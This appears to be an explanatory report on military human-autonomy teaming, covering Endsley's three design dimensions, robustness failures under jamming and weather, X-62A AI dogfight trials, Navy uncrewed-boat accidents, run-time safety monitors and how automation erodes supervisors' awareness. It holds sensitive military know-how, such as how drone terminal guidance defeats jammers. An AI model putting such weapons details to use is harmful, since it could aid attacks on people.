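# Robustness, Span of Control and Control Granularity in Military Human-Autonomy Teams

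## Where the three dimensions come from and what they assume

Human-autonomy teaming is the study and design of ways for people to share work with machines that can do parts of a task on their own. The typical military case is an uncrewed aircraft with its crew on the ground, but the same questions come up with software that defends a network or helps a headquarters plan a mission. Robustness, span of control and control granularity are three properties of the machine that affect how well the team works. Robustness is the range of conditions the machine can sense, understand and handle appropriately. Span of control is the breadth of functions it runs. Control granularity is the level of detail at which a person has to specify what it should do.

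Robustness, span of control and control granularity appear together in section 4.1.4 of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the first of three volumes on autonomous systems planned by the service's Office of the Chief Scientist. Mica Endsley, who researches how people work with automation, wrote it as chief scientist and signed the foreword on 1 June 2015. She had left the post by 22 June, when the Air Force's public affairs office announced the volume in *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems*. The announcement describes it as a "vision document" meant to guide the people who build autonomous systems for the service.

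A disclaimer at the front of the volume attributes its views only to the Office of the Chief Scientist, which advises the service but does not decide official policy. The three dimensions are therefore a scientist's proposal about what to watch for in a design, and the volume did not require any programme to adopt them. Endsley gave them about a page, and the list in her executive summary omits granularity and adds ease of interaction and transparency.

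### Autonomy and its levels

Endsley borrowed her definition of automation from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. An automated system works with little or no operator involvement but can do only the specific things its designers built it to do. Autonomy is software's ability to pursue a task or goal with little outside intervention, under conditions its designers did not fully foresee. In the U.S. Air Force volume, the two differ in degree. Autonomy uses more sensors and more complex software to cover a broader range of conditions and functions, and it can carry out high-level mission commands. Endsley described autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation".

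That description already contains all three dimensions. Working in broader conditions is robustness, performing a wider set of functions is span of control, and taking high-level commands is coarse granularity. "More autonomous", used loosely, can therefore refer to any of the three, as when Endsley wrote that a wider span makes a system more autonomous. A *level* of autonomy describes only how much of one function the machine performs. Endsley divided a function into four components: monitoring the situation, generating options, deciding between them, and acting. Different combinations of the four give the common levels.

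| Level of autonomy | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | The whole function |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out tasks, as a flight management system does | All decisions |
| Situation awareness support | Combines scattered data into information relevant to a decision | Deciding and acting |
| Decision aiding | Lists options and rates or ranks them | Choosing |
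| Supervisory control | Takes in information, decides and acts | Setting goals and intervening as needed |
| Full autonomy | Controls every aspect of the function | No guidance and no means of intervening |

Implementation aiding and situation awareness support automate different parts of the job, so the rows do not form a strict order. Each level applies to a function, not a whole vehicle. An aircraft can hold its altitude under supervisory control while a person searches the video for targets unaided, and either function can change level during a mission. Endsley called this flexible autonomy, and she wanted the airman to choose the level in most cases. The choice would depend on how much the airman trusts the system in the current situation, whether its work can be verified as it happens, how bad a mistake would be, how much the mission needs the machine's speed or expendability, and how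 easy the system is to work with.

Her example of full autonomy is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It watches continuously for an impending impact with the ground and projects possible escape paths. At the last possible instant it takes control, flies the recovery and returns the aircraft to the pilot with wings level. This is the top of the scale, and yet the system does exactly one thing. A high level can go with a very narrow span. (The example also sits a little awkwardly with the definition. For systems that act on their own in an emergency, Endsley asked elsewhere in the volume for a manual override, and full autonomy as she defined it has none.)

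### The person who has to step in

The consequences Endsley attached to each dimension all depend on what the human supervisor knows and can do, so her account of the supervisor comes first. In that account, situation awareness has three levels. For example, a remote pilot *perceives* that the fuel reading is falling faster than usual, *comprehends* that the aircraft is losing fuel and that the mission is in doubt, and *projects* that the aircraft will run out of fuel forty minutes short of base. A display that shows only the fuel figure supports perception but leaves comprehension and projection to the pilot.

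Automation tends to lower this awareness. A supervisor who is out of the loop is slow to notice that the automation, or the thing it controls, has gone wrong, and slow to diagnose the fault and take over. The U.S. Air Force volume gives three causes. Interfaces often provide too little feedback about the state of the system. People are bad at monitoring, and their vigilance can drop after as little as 30 minutes. They also take in information more passively when they watch a process than when they run it. Closer attention would not fix all of this, because even highly trained pilots who are paying attention do not understand every mode of their flight automation.

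People keep their awareness more easily when automation gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or chooses the course of action. This difference matters most when the automation is imperfect. One of Endsley's design rules is therefore to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that meets the need.

A supervisor also needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its performance justifies. Too much trust leads to complacency, and too little leads people to resist useful equipment. An overall reliability figure is not enough, because a system may do well over open water and badly over a crowded harbour, so the supervisor has to judge it for each task and situation. Workload, time pressure and the supervisor's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect this judgement. People lose trust quickly after a failure and regain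 it slowly.

### The three dimensions and the price of each

Endsley criticized earlier automation as often brittle, because it worked within preset assumptions about the world and could not easily cope at their boundaries. The person then becomes a troubleshooter who receives only the difficult cases, often with a poor idea of what the machine has been doing. Being out of the loop does the most harm at that moment. She expected more robust systems to improve mission performance. Her wording also covers how far the system includes the airman in finding a joint solution, but that concerns cooperation and is better left out of a definition about operating conditions.

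Span of control extends from one specific task within one function to a wide range of functions on a vehicle. Her example of a wide span is software that diagnoses a fault, corrects it, orders the maintenance and changes how the aircraft flies to compensate. Each of those actions alters something the crew may be counting on, so a system with a wide span has to keep people informed of what it has done across all the functions it runs.

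The U.S. Air Force volume sets out four levels of control granularity. Under manual control, the person does everything. Under programmable control, the person sets up each task in detail, including its parameters. Under playbook control, the person calls a play, which is a prepared sequence of behaviours. Under goal-based control, the person gives a single high-level command or goal and the machine works out the tasks. Workload should generally fall from manual to goal-based control, but the person's awareness may fall too, so coarser control needs extra measures to show the person how the tasks are going and what the system will do next.

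In section 4.1.4, Endsley cited no study for her claims about robustness or span. For granularity she cited one experimental result, from Kaber and Endsley (2004), which found that people who queue up tasks in advance have lower situation awareness. That result is suggestive, but queuing tasks is different from giving a coarse command. A pilot who enters twenty waypoints before take-off has given twenty fine commands early, whereas a pilot who names a goal has given one coarse command. Both then sit and watch, which is presumably why she thought the finding would also apply to coarse commands, but that inference needs evidence of its own.

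In the list, wide span and coarse control each have a drawback, while robustness appears only as a benefit. Earlier in the same volume, however, Endsley warned that extending software to cover more situations makes it more complex and therefore harder to understand and predict. Two years later, in *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) developed this concern into an "automation conundrum", in which greater reliability and robustness leave operators less aware and less able to take over.

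### Two patrol aircraft at one level

Two uncrewed aircraft might patrol the same stretch of coast, both under supervisory control for the function of flying the patrol. Software on board takes in the sensor data, decides on manoeuvres and carries them out, while a pilot on the ground sets the aim and can intervene.

The older aircraft flies well in clear air with satellite navigation and a steady data link, and it hands the problem back to the pilot when any of these fails. Its software runs the flight path and nothing else. The pilot types in every waypoint, with a height and a speed. The newer aircraft copes with icing, jamming and a lost link. Its software also points the camera, watches the engine and changes the route if oil pressure drops. Its pilot tells it to watch the coast between two headlands until dawn. The two are at the same level of autonomy for flying the patrol, and they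 differ on all three dimensions. The older aircraft keeps its pilot busy with data entry and sudden faults. The newer one leaves its pilot with little to type and a great deal to keep track of. (Most of the service's remotely piloted aircraft in 2015 were closer to the older one: Endsley described pilots steering them by hand, from waypoint to waypoint or through flight management computers.)

If route planning counts as a function of its own, the two aircraft do differ in level of automation, because route planning is manual on the older aircraft and automated on the newer one. How clearly granularity can be separated from level therefore depends on how finely one divides the functions, and Endsley gave no rule for dividing them. Span and robustness are easier to separate from level, because adding engine monitoring to the software or improving its response to ice does not change how much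 of the flying it does.

### Words with two meanings

"Span of control" causes confusion because it has an older meaning in management, the number of subordinates who report to one boss. Many writers on robotics similarly use it for the number of vehicles under one operator. Endsley instead uses it for the number of functions a machine runs, so a single aircraft whose software runs a dozen functions has a wider span of control than any of twenty drones that can only follow a route, even if one pilot operates all twenty. From here on, span of control means the breadth of functions the autonomous system runs, and fan-out means the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively.

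Granularity has a similar but smaller problem. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, called goal-level command "low granularity of control", but other writers use high and low differently. Calling step-by-step commands "fine" and goal-level commands "coarse" avoids this confusion.

### What the scheme takes for granted

All three dimensions assume that a person will still be involved. Endsley's reasons were partly technical. More complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more bugs, and an adversary will produce situations that the designers never considered. But she also thought that better machines would still need people, because a military force has to direct its systems, judge whether they have succeeded and coordinate them with everyone else. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, also required designs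 that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement over the use of force. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon that had lost its communications link from engaging targets that an authorised operator had not selected.

The scheme also assumes that the person has time to act. The U.S. Air Force volume allows exceptions, such as an incoming missile, a cyber attack that unfolds in milliseconds, a collision, or a pilot who has lost consciousness. In those cases the machine may have to act alone, and the drawbacks Endsley listed apply much less, because they affect an attentive supervisor who has a chance to step in. The F-16's collision avoidance system is again a clear example. The pilot gives it no commands during the recovery, so control granularity is hardly relevant.

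### What the second volume kept

The second volume appeared in March 2019 under Endsley's successor, Greg Zacharias, with a similar disclaimer. In *Autonomous Horizons*, Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) restated her list of problems, from software that is not robust enough to badly calibrated trust. They kept her three-level model of situation awareness and her explanation of out-of-the-loop errors, but not the three dimensions as a set. They mention control granularity and robustness in passing, among the things earlier researchers had wanted from flexible autonomy, and then take what they call "a slightly simpler approach".

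That approach requires three kinds of flexibility, which depend on the system's proficiency and on people's trust in it. Task flexibility is the ability to change task or goal as the mission requires. Peer flexibility is the ability to act as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change the method used on a problem. This approach is not obviously simpler, and the three kinds of flexibility do not correspond exactly to the 2015 list. Cognitive flexibility is largely a proposed way to achieve robustness, since Zacharias and colleagues blamed brittleness on designs with a single way of reasoning. Task flexibility is related to span, but it concerns switching between tasks more than running many at once. Peer flexibility is closest to Endsley's shifting levels of autonomy. One example Zacharias and colleagues give of it is an F-16 system that Endsley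 had classed as fully autonomous. They describe the system as a subordinate that becomes the pilot in control when the human does not respond to its warnings.

Of the three dimensions, granularity changed its status the most. Endsley treated coarse control as a setting that a designer could choose and that had drawbacks. Zacharias and colleagues declined to define autonomy formally and instead offered a working test, that people should be able to tell an autonomous system what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without having to tell it how. By that test, coarse control is expected of any autonomous system. Their chapter on trust is closer to Endsley's view, and describes a prototype whose operator can switch between steering one vehicle by hand and calling a play for several.

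They also reported that in 2012 the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy and instead specify which cognitive functions belong to the human and which to the computer, in each phase of a mission and at each echelon of command. Endsley took her definition of automation from the same study but kept the levels. Her version partly answers the Board's objection because it assigns a level to each function separately and lets that level change over time, but it cannot describe a whole system with one number. Zacharias and colleagues did not fully drop the idea of levels either, and went on to discuss a well-known taxonomy that grades automation from low to high at each stage of information processing.

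The three original dimensions have survived mainly in work that Endsley wrote or led. In a 2018 talk, she repeated the definitions almost word for word and added that teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles will need coarse control, high robustness and a wide span of control, along with shared situation awareness and informed trust. *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies report by a committee she chaired for the Air Force Research Laboratory, treats level of automation and granularity of control under separate headings. It still lists brittleness among the main limits of artificial intelligence in military operations and finds that people struggle to monitor complex automation.

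## Robustness: the range of conditions the system can handle

Endsley defines robustness by how well a system can sense, understand and handle a range of conditions, and a system can fail at any of the three. An uncrewed aircraft flying up a valley in bad weather may fail to sense a ridge because its camera image is entirely white. It may detect the ridge but mistake it for cloud. Or it may identify the ridge correctly but make a turn too wide for the valley. A system is robust to a condition only if it does all three well enough for the mission. Calling a system robust therefore means little without a list of conditions, since an aircraft that copes with icing may still fail in glare.

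### Reliability, resilience and capability

Reliability is how often a system succeeds in the conditions its designers built it for. A factory robot that makes ten thousand identical welds without a fault is very reliable. But if someone moves the parts five centimetres to the left, it may miss every weld, because it is not robust to a shift in position.

Resilience is recovery after damage. The U.S. Air Force volume uses the word for satellite networks that reconfigure themselves after an attack and maintain their essential functions. Resilience partly overlaps with robustness, since a designer can include the loss of a satellite among the conditions the system should handle. Raw capability is a system's best performance under favorable conditions. Software that can out-turn an expert pilot in clear air is highly capable, but that performance is no evidence of how well it would fly in cloud.

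A simple sum connects reliability and robustness. For every condition *c* that the system may meet, multiply how often the condition occurs by how often the system fails in it, then add up the results:

P(failure) = Σ P(*c*) × P(failure | *c*)

P(*c*) is the share of missions in which condition *c* occurs, and P(failure | *c*) is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose a patrol aircraft encounters only three conditions, with the invented numbers below.

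| Condition | Failure rate in it | Share of test flights | Adds to test failures | Share of combat flights | Adds to combat failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, navigation intact | 0.5% | 95% | 0.475 points | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Haze or glare | 5% | 4.5% | 0.225 points | 20% | 1 point |
| Satellite navigation jammed | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 30% | 18 points |
| **All flights** | | 100% | **1%** | 100% | **19.25%** |

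The aircraft is 99% reliable in tests but fails about nineteen times as often in combat, with the same software. A headline figure such as 99% holds only for a particular mix of conditions, which the figure itself does not show.

The test figure can also lead engineers to prioritize the wrong fault. Halving the failure rate in clear air lowers the test total from 1% to 0.76% but barely changes the combat total, which falls from 19.25% to about 19.1%. Halving the failure rate under jamming lowers the test total less, to 0.85%, but brings the combat total down to 10.25%. The sum also omits any condition that nobody thought to list.

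### Why war is hard on robustness

Hazards occur together, but designers often study them one at a time. Ten hazards that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and some combinations are much worse than the same hazards separately. For example, an aircraft can navigate by matching camera images to the ground when its satellite navigation is jammed, and by satellite when haze obscures the ground. It can do neither when haze and jamming occur together, and the separate failure rates in the table don't show this.

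Sensors also limit robustness, because software cannot respond to what no instrument measures. Fog, snow and darkness degrade both ordinary and infrared cameras, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. The American firm Skydio told CSIS that its drones can navigate without GPS by tracking visual features around them, but that above 30 metres their cameras originally found too few features to hold a stable course. Better software and more data raised that ceiling to 300 metres.

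Jamming deliberately blocks a measurement or a command link by broadcasting strong radio energy on the band that carries satellite navigation or control signals. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use large transmitters to cover wider areas. Ukraine's jammers sometimes disrupt its own drones. A drone attacking the protected equipment meets its worst conditions in the last seconds of flight, when it comes within range of the portable jammers.

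Unlike weather, an enemy looks for a system's weak points, so P(*c*) in the sum is partly the enemy's choice. If an opponent can jam every mission, the failure rate of the aircraft in the table rises from 19% to 60%. The relevant measure is therefore the worst failure rate the enemy can cause with the resources it is willing to commit. The enemy also keeps creating new conditions. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage, and Ukrainian developers have to repeatedly retrain their target-recognition software on new footage to keep up.

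Skydio built its older X2 drone to U.S. military requirements from the early 2010s, which were written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare or absent. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming broke its links and cut its range, which hurt the drone's reputation. Skydio says it had warned of this problem.

### When the supervisor gets no warning

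A brittle system does less harm if it can detect that it has left the conditions it handles well. Suppose the aircraft in the table could detect jamming, and nothing else, and handed control back to its pilot each time. In 1,000 combat missions, it would hand over control in 300 and fail without warning in 12 or 13 of the other 700, a little under 2%. Without the detector, it would fail without warning in about 190 of the 1,000 missions. The pilot may fly no better than the software under jamming, but would know which 300 missions need attention.

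An experimental Air Force program for recognising targets did well in perfect conditions, when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy dropped to about 25%, while its confidence stood at 90%. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff, described the program in 2021, in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

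A supervisor who relied on the confidence figure would expect ten errors in 100 identifications and get about 75. Many proposed safeguards send low-confidence identifications to a person for checking, which would have caught few of these errors. The wrong confidence figure also makes it hard for the supervisor to calibrate their trust in the machine.

Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who explains that a program trained on too many images of one type, or from one vantage point, performs poorly on other types or from other vantage points. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but the Air Force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, so developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones.

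The figures come from an official's remarks, without a sample size or a test report. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which change reduced performance. The case is good evidence that accuracy and confidence can differ this much, but poor evidence of how often they do. The 25% figure comes from one experimental program in 2021 and does not apply to current ones.

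To protect against this problem, Endsley proposed in 2015 that autonomous systems check their own health, including whether the situation still fits the assumptions behind their design. She also wanted airmen to train with the system outside its intended conditions, so that they would learn the signs that it was near its limits. That training doesn't help when the system gives no such signs, as with an unchanging 90%.

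### From simulator to fighter jet

Moving from simulation to flight changes the conditions a system must handle. The US Air Force has studied this change on the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at its Test Pilot School. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used the jet in Air Combat Evolution, a programme that trains software to dogfight. The software began in simulators, where it beat human pilots five times out of five, as Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported from a DARPA video. Its developers had not yet trained it to respect the rules of combat training or the limits that keep a pilot from damaging the aircraft, so the wins show what it could do in simulation without those constraints.

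In December 2022, four development teams flew their software on the real aircraft, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the flights had no major problems but showed "some differences" from simulation. Shield AI, one of the teams, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its software closed on the other aircraft too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range, and engineers built it into the training. The company says later flights were safer and more precise.

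The jet then flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. Officials declined to tell reporters how often the software had won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely.

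The record is impressive, but it does not provide a failure rate. Kohler reports that the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023. The flights also carried several different programs, so they cannot be treated as 21 trials of one system. The range of conditions was also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions beyond air-to-air combat. The flights tested the software against real aerodynamics and real delays, but not against most of the difficulties of war listed in the previous pages.

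Work since then has begun to fill some of these gaps. Lockheed Martin has flown missile-evasion software on the X-62A, and *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports the company's claim that engineers could feed lessons from flight back into simulation and test updates within hours. This claim comes from the seller and concerns how quickly the software can be fixed. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that software was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that automates its sensors and flight controls, with a pilot on board who can take over with a switch. The next tests are meant to involve several aircraft and opponents beyond visual range, and DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such software performs and whether people can trust it in the confusion of war.

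### Boats in ordinary water

Two Navy trials off California went wrong in the summer of 2025 without enemy interference. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that had turned the engine on, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

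In the other accident, in July, one uncrewed boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and fell back into the water. Jeans, who reported this for Reuters that August and obtained videos of the crash, identified the makers of the two boats as Saronic and BlackSea. Four people told him that the vessel in the June accident was also BlackSea's.

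A single unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other people said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company said it stood behind its product.

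If the account is right, the weak point was the interface between two companies' software. The combination can be brittle even when each part is reliable alone, because neither supplier's tests cover unexpected messages from the other's software. The conditions were ordinary, since any skipper expects to be towed occasionally or to find a stopped boat ahead. In April, the Navy office in charge had publicly celebrated a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats, and that success may have been genuine. Two accidents do not give a failure rate either, without a count of the runs that had no accidents.

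### One condition beaten: terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian engineers have focused on one condition, the loss of the radio link in the last part of an attack. The pilot of a small first-person-view drone steers by live video, and a jammer or a hill can cut the signal near the target. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds even when the link works. These delays make a moving vehicle very hard to hit with manual steering.

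With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, picks a target on the screen and locks on while the video is still good. Software on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers the final approach without a link to the pilot. Lock-on distance is decisive because the drone needs its pilot until it locks on. CSIS reports that target recognition used to work at about 300 metres, roughly the reach of a portable jammer, and now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 1 kilometre, the drone can lock on before it enters the jammed zone.

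The best-known success rates come from CSIS's interviews. Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure but called it preliminary.

| Who supplies the figure | Flown by hand | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, from interviews with officials and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Frontline operators, in CSIS interviews | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No separate figure |
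| Azhnyuk, on one brigade that uses his products | 20% | 80% |

These are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, and the size of the gain depends on the comparison. CSIS says that a strike becomes three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Some of the benefit may therefore come from replacing skill that most pilots lack, and the rest from defeating jammers. The success rate also depends on where the count begins, because counting from lock-on leaves out every drone lost on the way.

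A drone pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the targeting systems his unit had tried were "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Yet CSIS describes products that can strike targets moving at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour. Both accounts could be true, because holding a lock on a truck on an open road is a different condition from holding it while the truck bounces across a field. Azhnyuk's developers have been working through a list of such conditions, including vehicles that drive through shadows and soldiers who hide under trees.

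The Institute for the Study of War (2025) observes that machine learning is easier to put into drones when the model has a predictable, specific job, such as terminal guidance. Steering towards an image for a few hundred metres involves far fewer conditions than finding the right target, which the pilot still does in this arrangement. The drawback is that nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

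In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such features, only about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, described drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone. This is evidence of wider use, but the success rates still come from the 2025 interviews and developers' claims.

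### What testing can establish

Engineers test for robustness by running a system in as many conditions as they can afford. Simulation is cheap and lets them vary one condition at a time, but it includes only the conditions somebody has programmed. Flights and sea trials cost far more but also expose the system to conditions missing from the simulation. In an Air Force Research Laboratory account of the X-62A, an official says it is critical to fly software after training it in simulation, to find out how simulation and flight differ.

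To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time in a single condition, testers need about 300 independent live trials in that condition without a failure. Covering the 1,024 combinations of ten hazards would take more than 300,000 trials. No flight-test programme will run that many, so testers have to judge what the system will meet and choose which conditions to test. They can have a team play the enemy and search for weak spots, which is much better than sampling at random. But that team can try only the tricks it thinks of, and the real opponent will keep adapting after the system enters service.

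Software that learns from data may cover a broader range of conditions, because designers do not have to foresee every situation and write a rule for it. But Endsley judged in 2015 that the methods then available for validating such systems were "generally insufficient" for safety-critical use. She also wrote that software that stops learning after training may turn brittle as the world changes, but that if it continues to learn, it may behave differently from one aircraft to the next. Continued learning also means that the software in service is no longer the version that passed the test.

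### Monitors and safe fallbacks

Because nobody can test every condition, engineers also add a simpler program that enforces a few hard limits. This run-time monitor lets the main software or a human pilot fly until the aircraft is about to break a limit, then triggers a fallback manoeuvre. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system works this way. The X-62A also has a system of safety trips, which, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's account, let engineers fly new software within hours of an update without airworthiness problems. The safety system limited the consequences of a software failure enough for engineers to accept the risk, but it did not make the software itself more robust.

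Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more refined monitor, which they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Engineers give it a model of how the aircraft moves, a fallback manoeuvre and a safety margin for each limit. For an altitude floor, the margin is simply the aircraft's height minus the height of the floor. The monitor then continually predicts what would happen if the fallback began at this moment, and computes

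room to escape = the smaller of (lowest margin along the predicted path, margin at its end)

The second quantity measures whether the path ends in a state from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. As long as the result is above zero, the aircraft can still escape to safety. As it shrinks towards zero, the monitor mixes more of the fallback into the pilot's commands. The blending value ranges from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the fallback does. Older monitors often switch abruptly between the two, which tends to ruin the task the aircraft was performing.

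The team flew 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two altitudes, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. In another, the pilot flew straight at a boundary drawn on the map. The monitor turned the jet parallel to the boundary and, for about 25 seconds, almost entirely overrode the pilot's attempts to roll back towards it.

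Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points. They capped the commanded g-force at 4 g, which, according to their model, guaranteed that the aircraft would stay within that limit. In flight, the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a harmless fraction of a g, because the real aircraft responds with a delay that the model does not fully capture. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies only to the model, and the monitor itself can handle only a limited range of conditions. The model also ignores wind, and the fallback assumes that the aircraft is upright. Even if the 14 points had been independent trials of one condition, 14 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19%.

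A human flew these tests, although the same monitor is meant to supervise software. An earlier simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a monitor to supervise a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A in a scenario where the jet had to avoid another aircraft.

Monitors can handle unlisted conditions because they respond to effects, whatever the cause. If an aircraft sinks towards its altitude floor, the monitor responds in the same way whether the reason is a software bug, a misleading sensor reading or a situation nobody imagined, provided its own altitude reading is right. This works for dangers that an instrument can measure, such as height, g-force or distance from a boundary. It would not have helped with the targeting program of 2021, since no instrument on the aircraft measures whether an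 object in a picture is really a missile. The fallback there is to withhold the identification and ask a person, but that depends on the same confidence figure that failed.

A fallback also has to be safe where the system is. An aircraft can usually level off or turn away. The natural choice for a boat with a software fault is to stop, but off California the second vessel ran into a stopped boat.

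## Does a more robust system become harder to oversee?

Monitors and fallbacks protect only against dangers that an instrument can measure. The supervisor is the last safeguard against all other dangers, and improving the machine tends to weaken that safeguard, according to Endsley's automation conundrum (2017). Endsley (2018) attributes the problem both to adding automation to a system and to making that automation more reliable and robust.

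The argument that a more robust system is harder to oversee has three steps. First, when a machine rarely fails, people watch it less, because they seldom find a problem and have other work to do. Second, watching less leaves them knowing less about what the machine and its surroundings are doing. Third, because they know less, they notice a failure later, take longer to understand it and more often respond badly. Each step is a claim about what people usually do, so experiments can test it, and a good design might change that behavior.

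The pilot of the older patrol aircraft described earlier has to solve a problem on most flights, and so keeps an eye on the instruments. The pilot of the newer one might go two months without a problem. When ice and jamming occur together and the software can no longer handle the conditions, that pilot hasn't been following the flight closely and has to work out where the aircraft is, what it has been doing and why the software failed.

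The conundrum combines two changes that experiments usually study separately. Adding automation means the machine does more of the job, while making the machine more robust means it fails less often at the job it already has. Both may lower the operator's awareness, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### The oversight model

Endsley included the conundrum in a broader human-autonomy system oversight model. The model centres on the supervisor's situation awareness, which has to cover the environment and the state of both the task and the automation. The supervisor's ability to oversee the machine and step in depends on that awareness and on workload.

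In the model, a person's awareness depends on their attention and engagement. Trust and competing tasks shift attention towards or away from the automation, while engagement is how actively the person processes information. Greater robustness reduces awareness in the model by increasing trust, which draws attention away from the automation.

Designers can adjust both the interface and the "interaction paradigm", which is how work is divided between person and machine. The interface can make the machine's state and limits easy to notice, and can support the person when control passes from one to the other. The interaction paradigm sets the level of automation for each function, when that level changes, and how detailed the person's commands are.

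Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, recommends using the model at the concept stage of a design to get a "big picture" of the human, task, system and environmental factors. That recommendation is fair, because a designer can use the model to predict that awareness should fall as trust rises, but the model has no equation for how far. The size of that drop determines whether a more robust machine leaves the team better or worse off.

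### Do people stop watching?

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known experiment on this question in 1993. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator kept a drifting cursor on target with a joystick and balanced the fuel in a set of tanks. An automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, but it missed some, which the volunteers had to catch themselves.

For some volunteers, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two rates from one block to the next. Volunteers with the alternating routine caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a steady routine caught only about 33%. The gap opened after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught almost everything regardless of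 the routine's reliability.

So people do quickly stop watching, but the experiment ties this to having other work to do and a machine that always behaves the same way. The average failure rate cannot explain why users of the alternating routine were so much more alert, because that routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, which lies between the rates of the two steady routines. In 2007, Bailey and Scerbo reported that people monitored worse as the automation became more reliable, which is closer to the conundrum's claim.

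The failure rates are also much higher than those of equipment in service. Even the better of the steady routines missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. Endsley listed reports from California in which Waymo's experimental cars averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements (moments when the software gave up control or the driver took it) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. At 30 miles an hour, the 2017 average is more than 180 hours between disengagements. Monitoring probably gets worse over such long periods, but half-hour laboratory sessions cannot show by how much.

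Random failures are another simplification, because they let volunteers learn only how often the machine fails. A pilot who has spent a year with one aircraft also learns *when* it fails, and may relax in clear air and watch more closely as soon as haze appears. That pilot's average attention would be low but well directed. The psychologist Neville Moray made a related objection to the word "complacency". Moray argued that a person with several jobs should check a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one, so a missed failure proves poor monitoring only if the person checked less than the risk justified.

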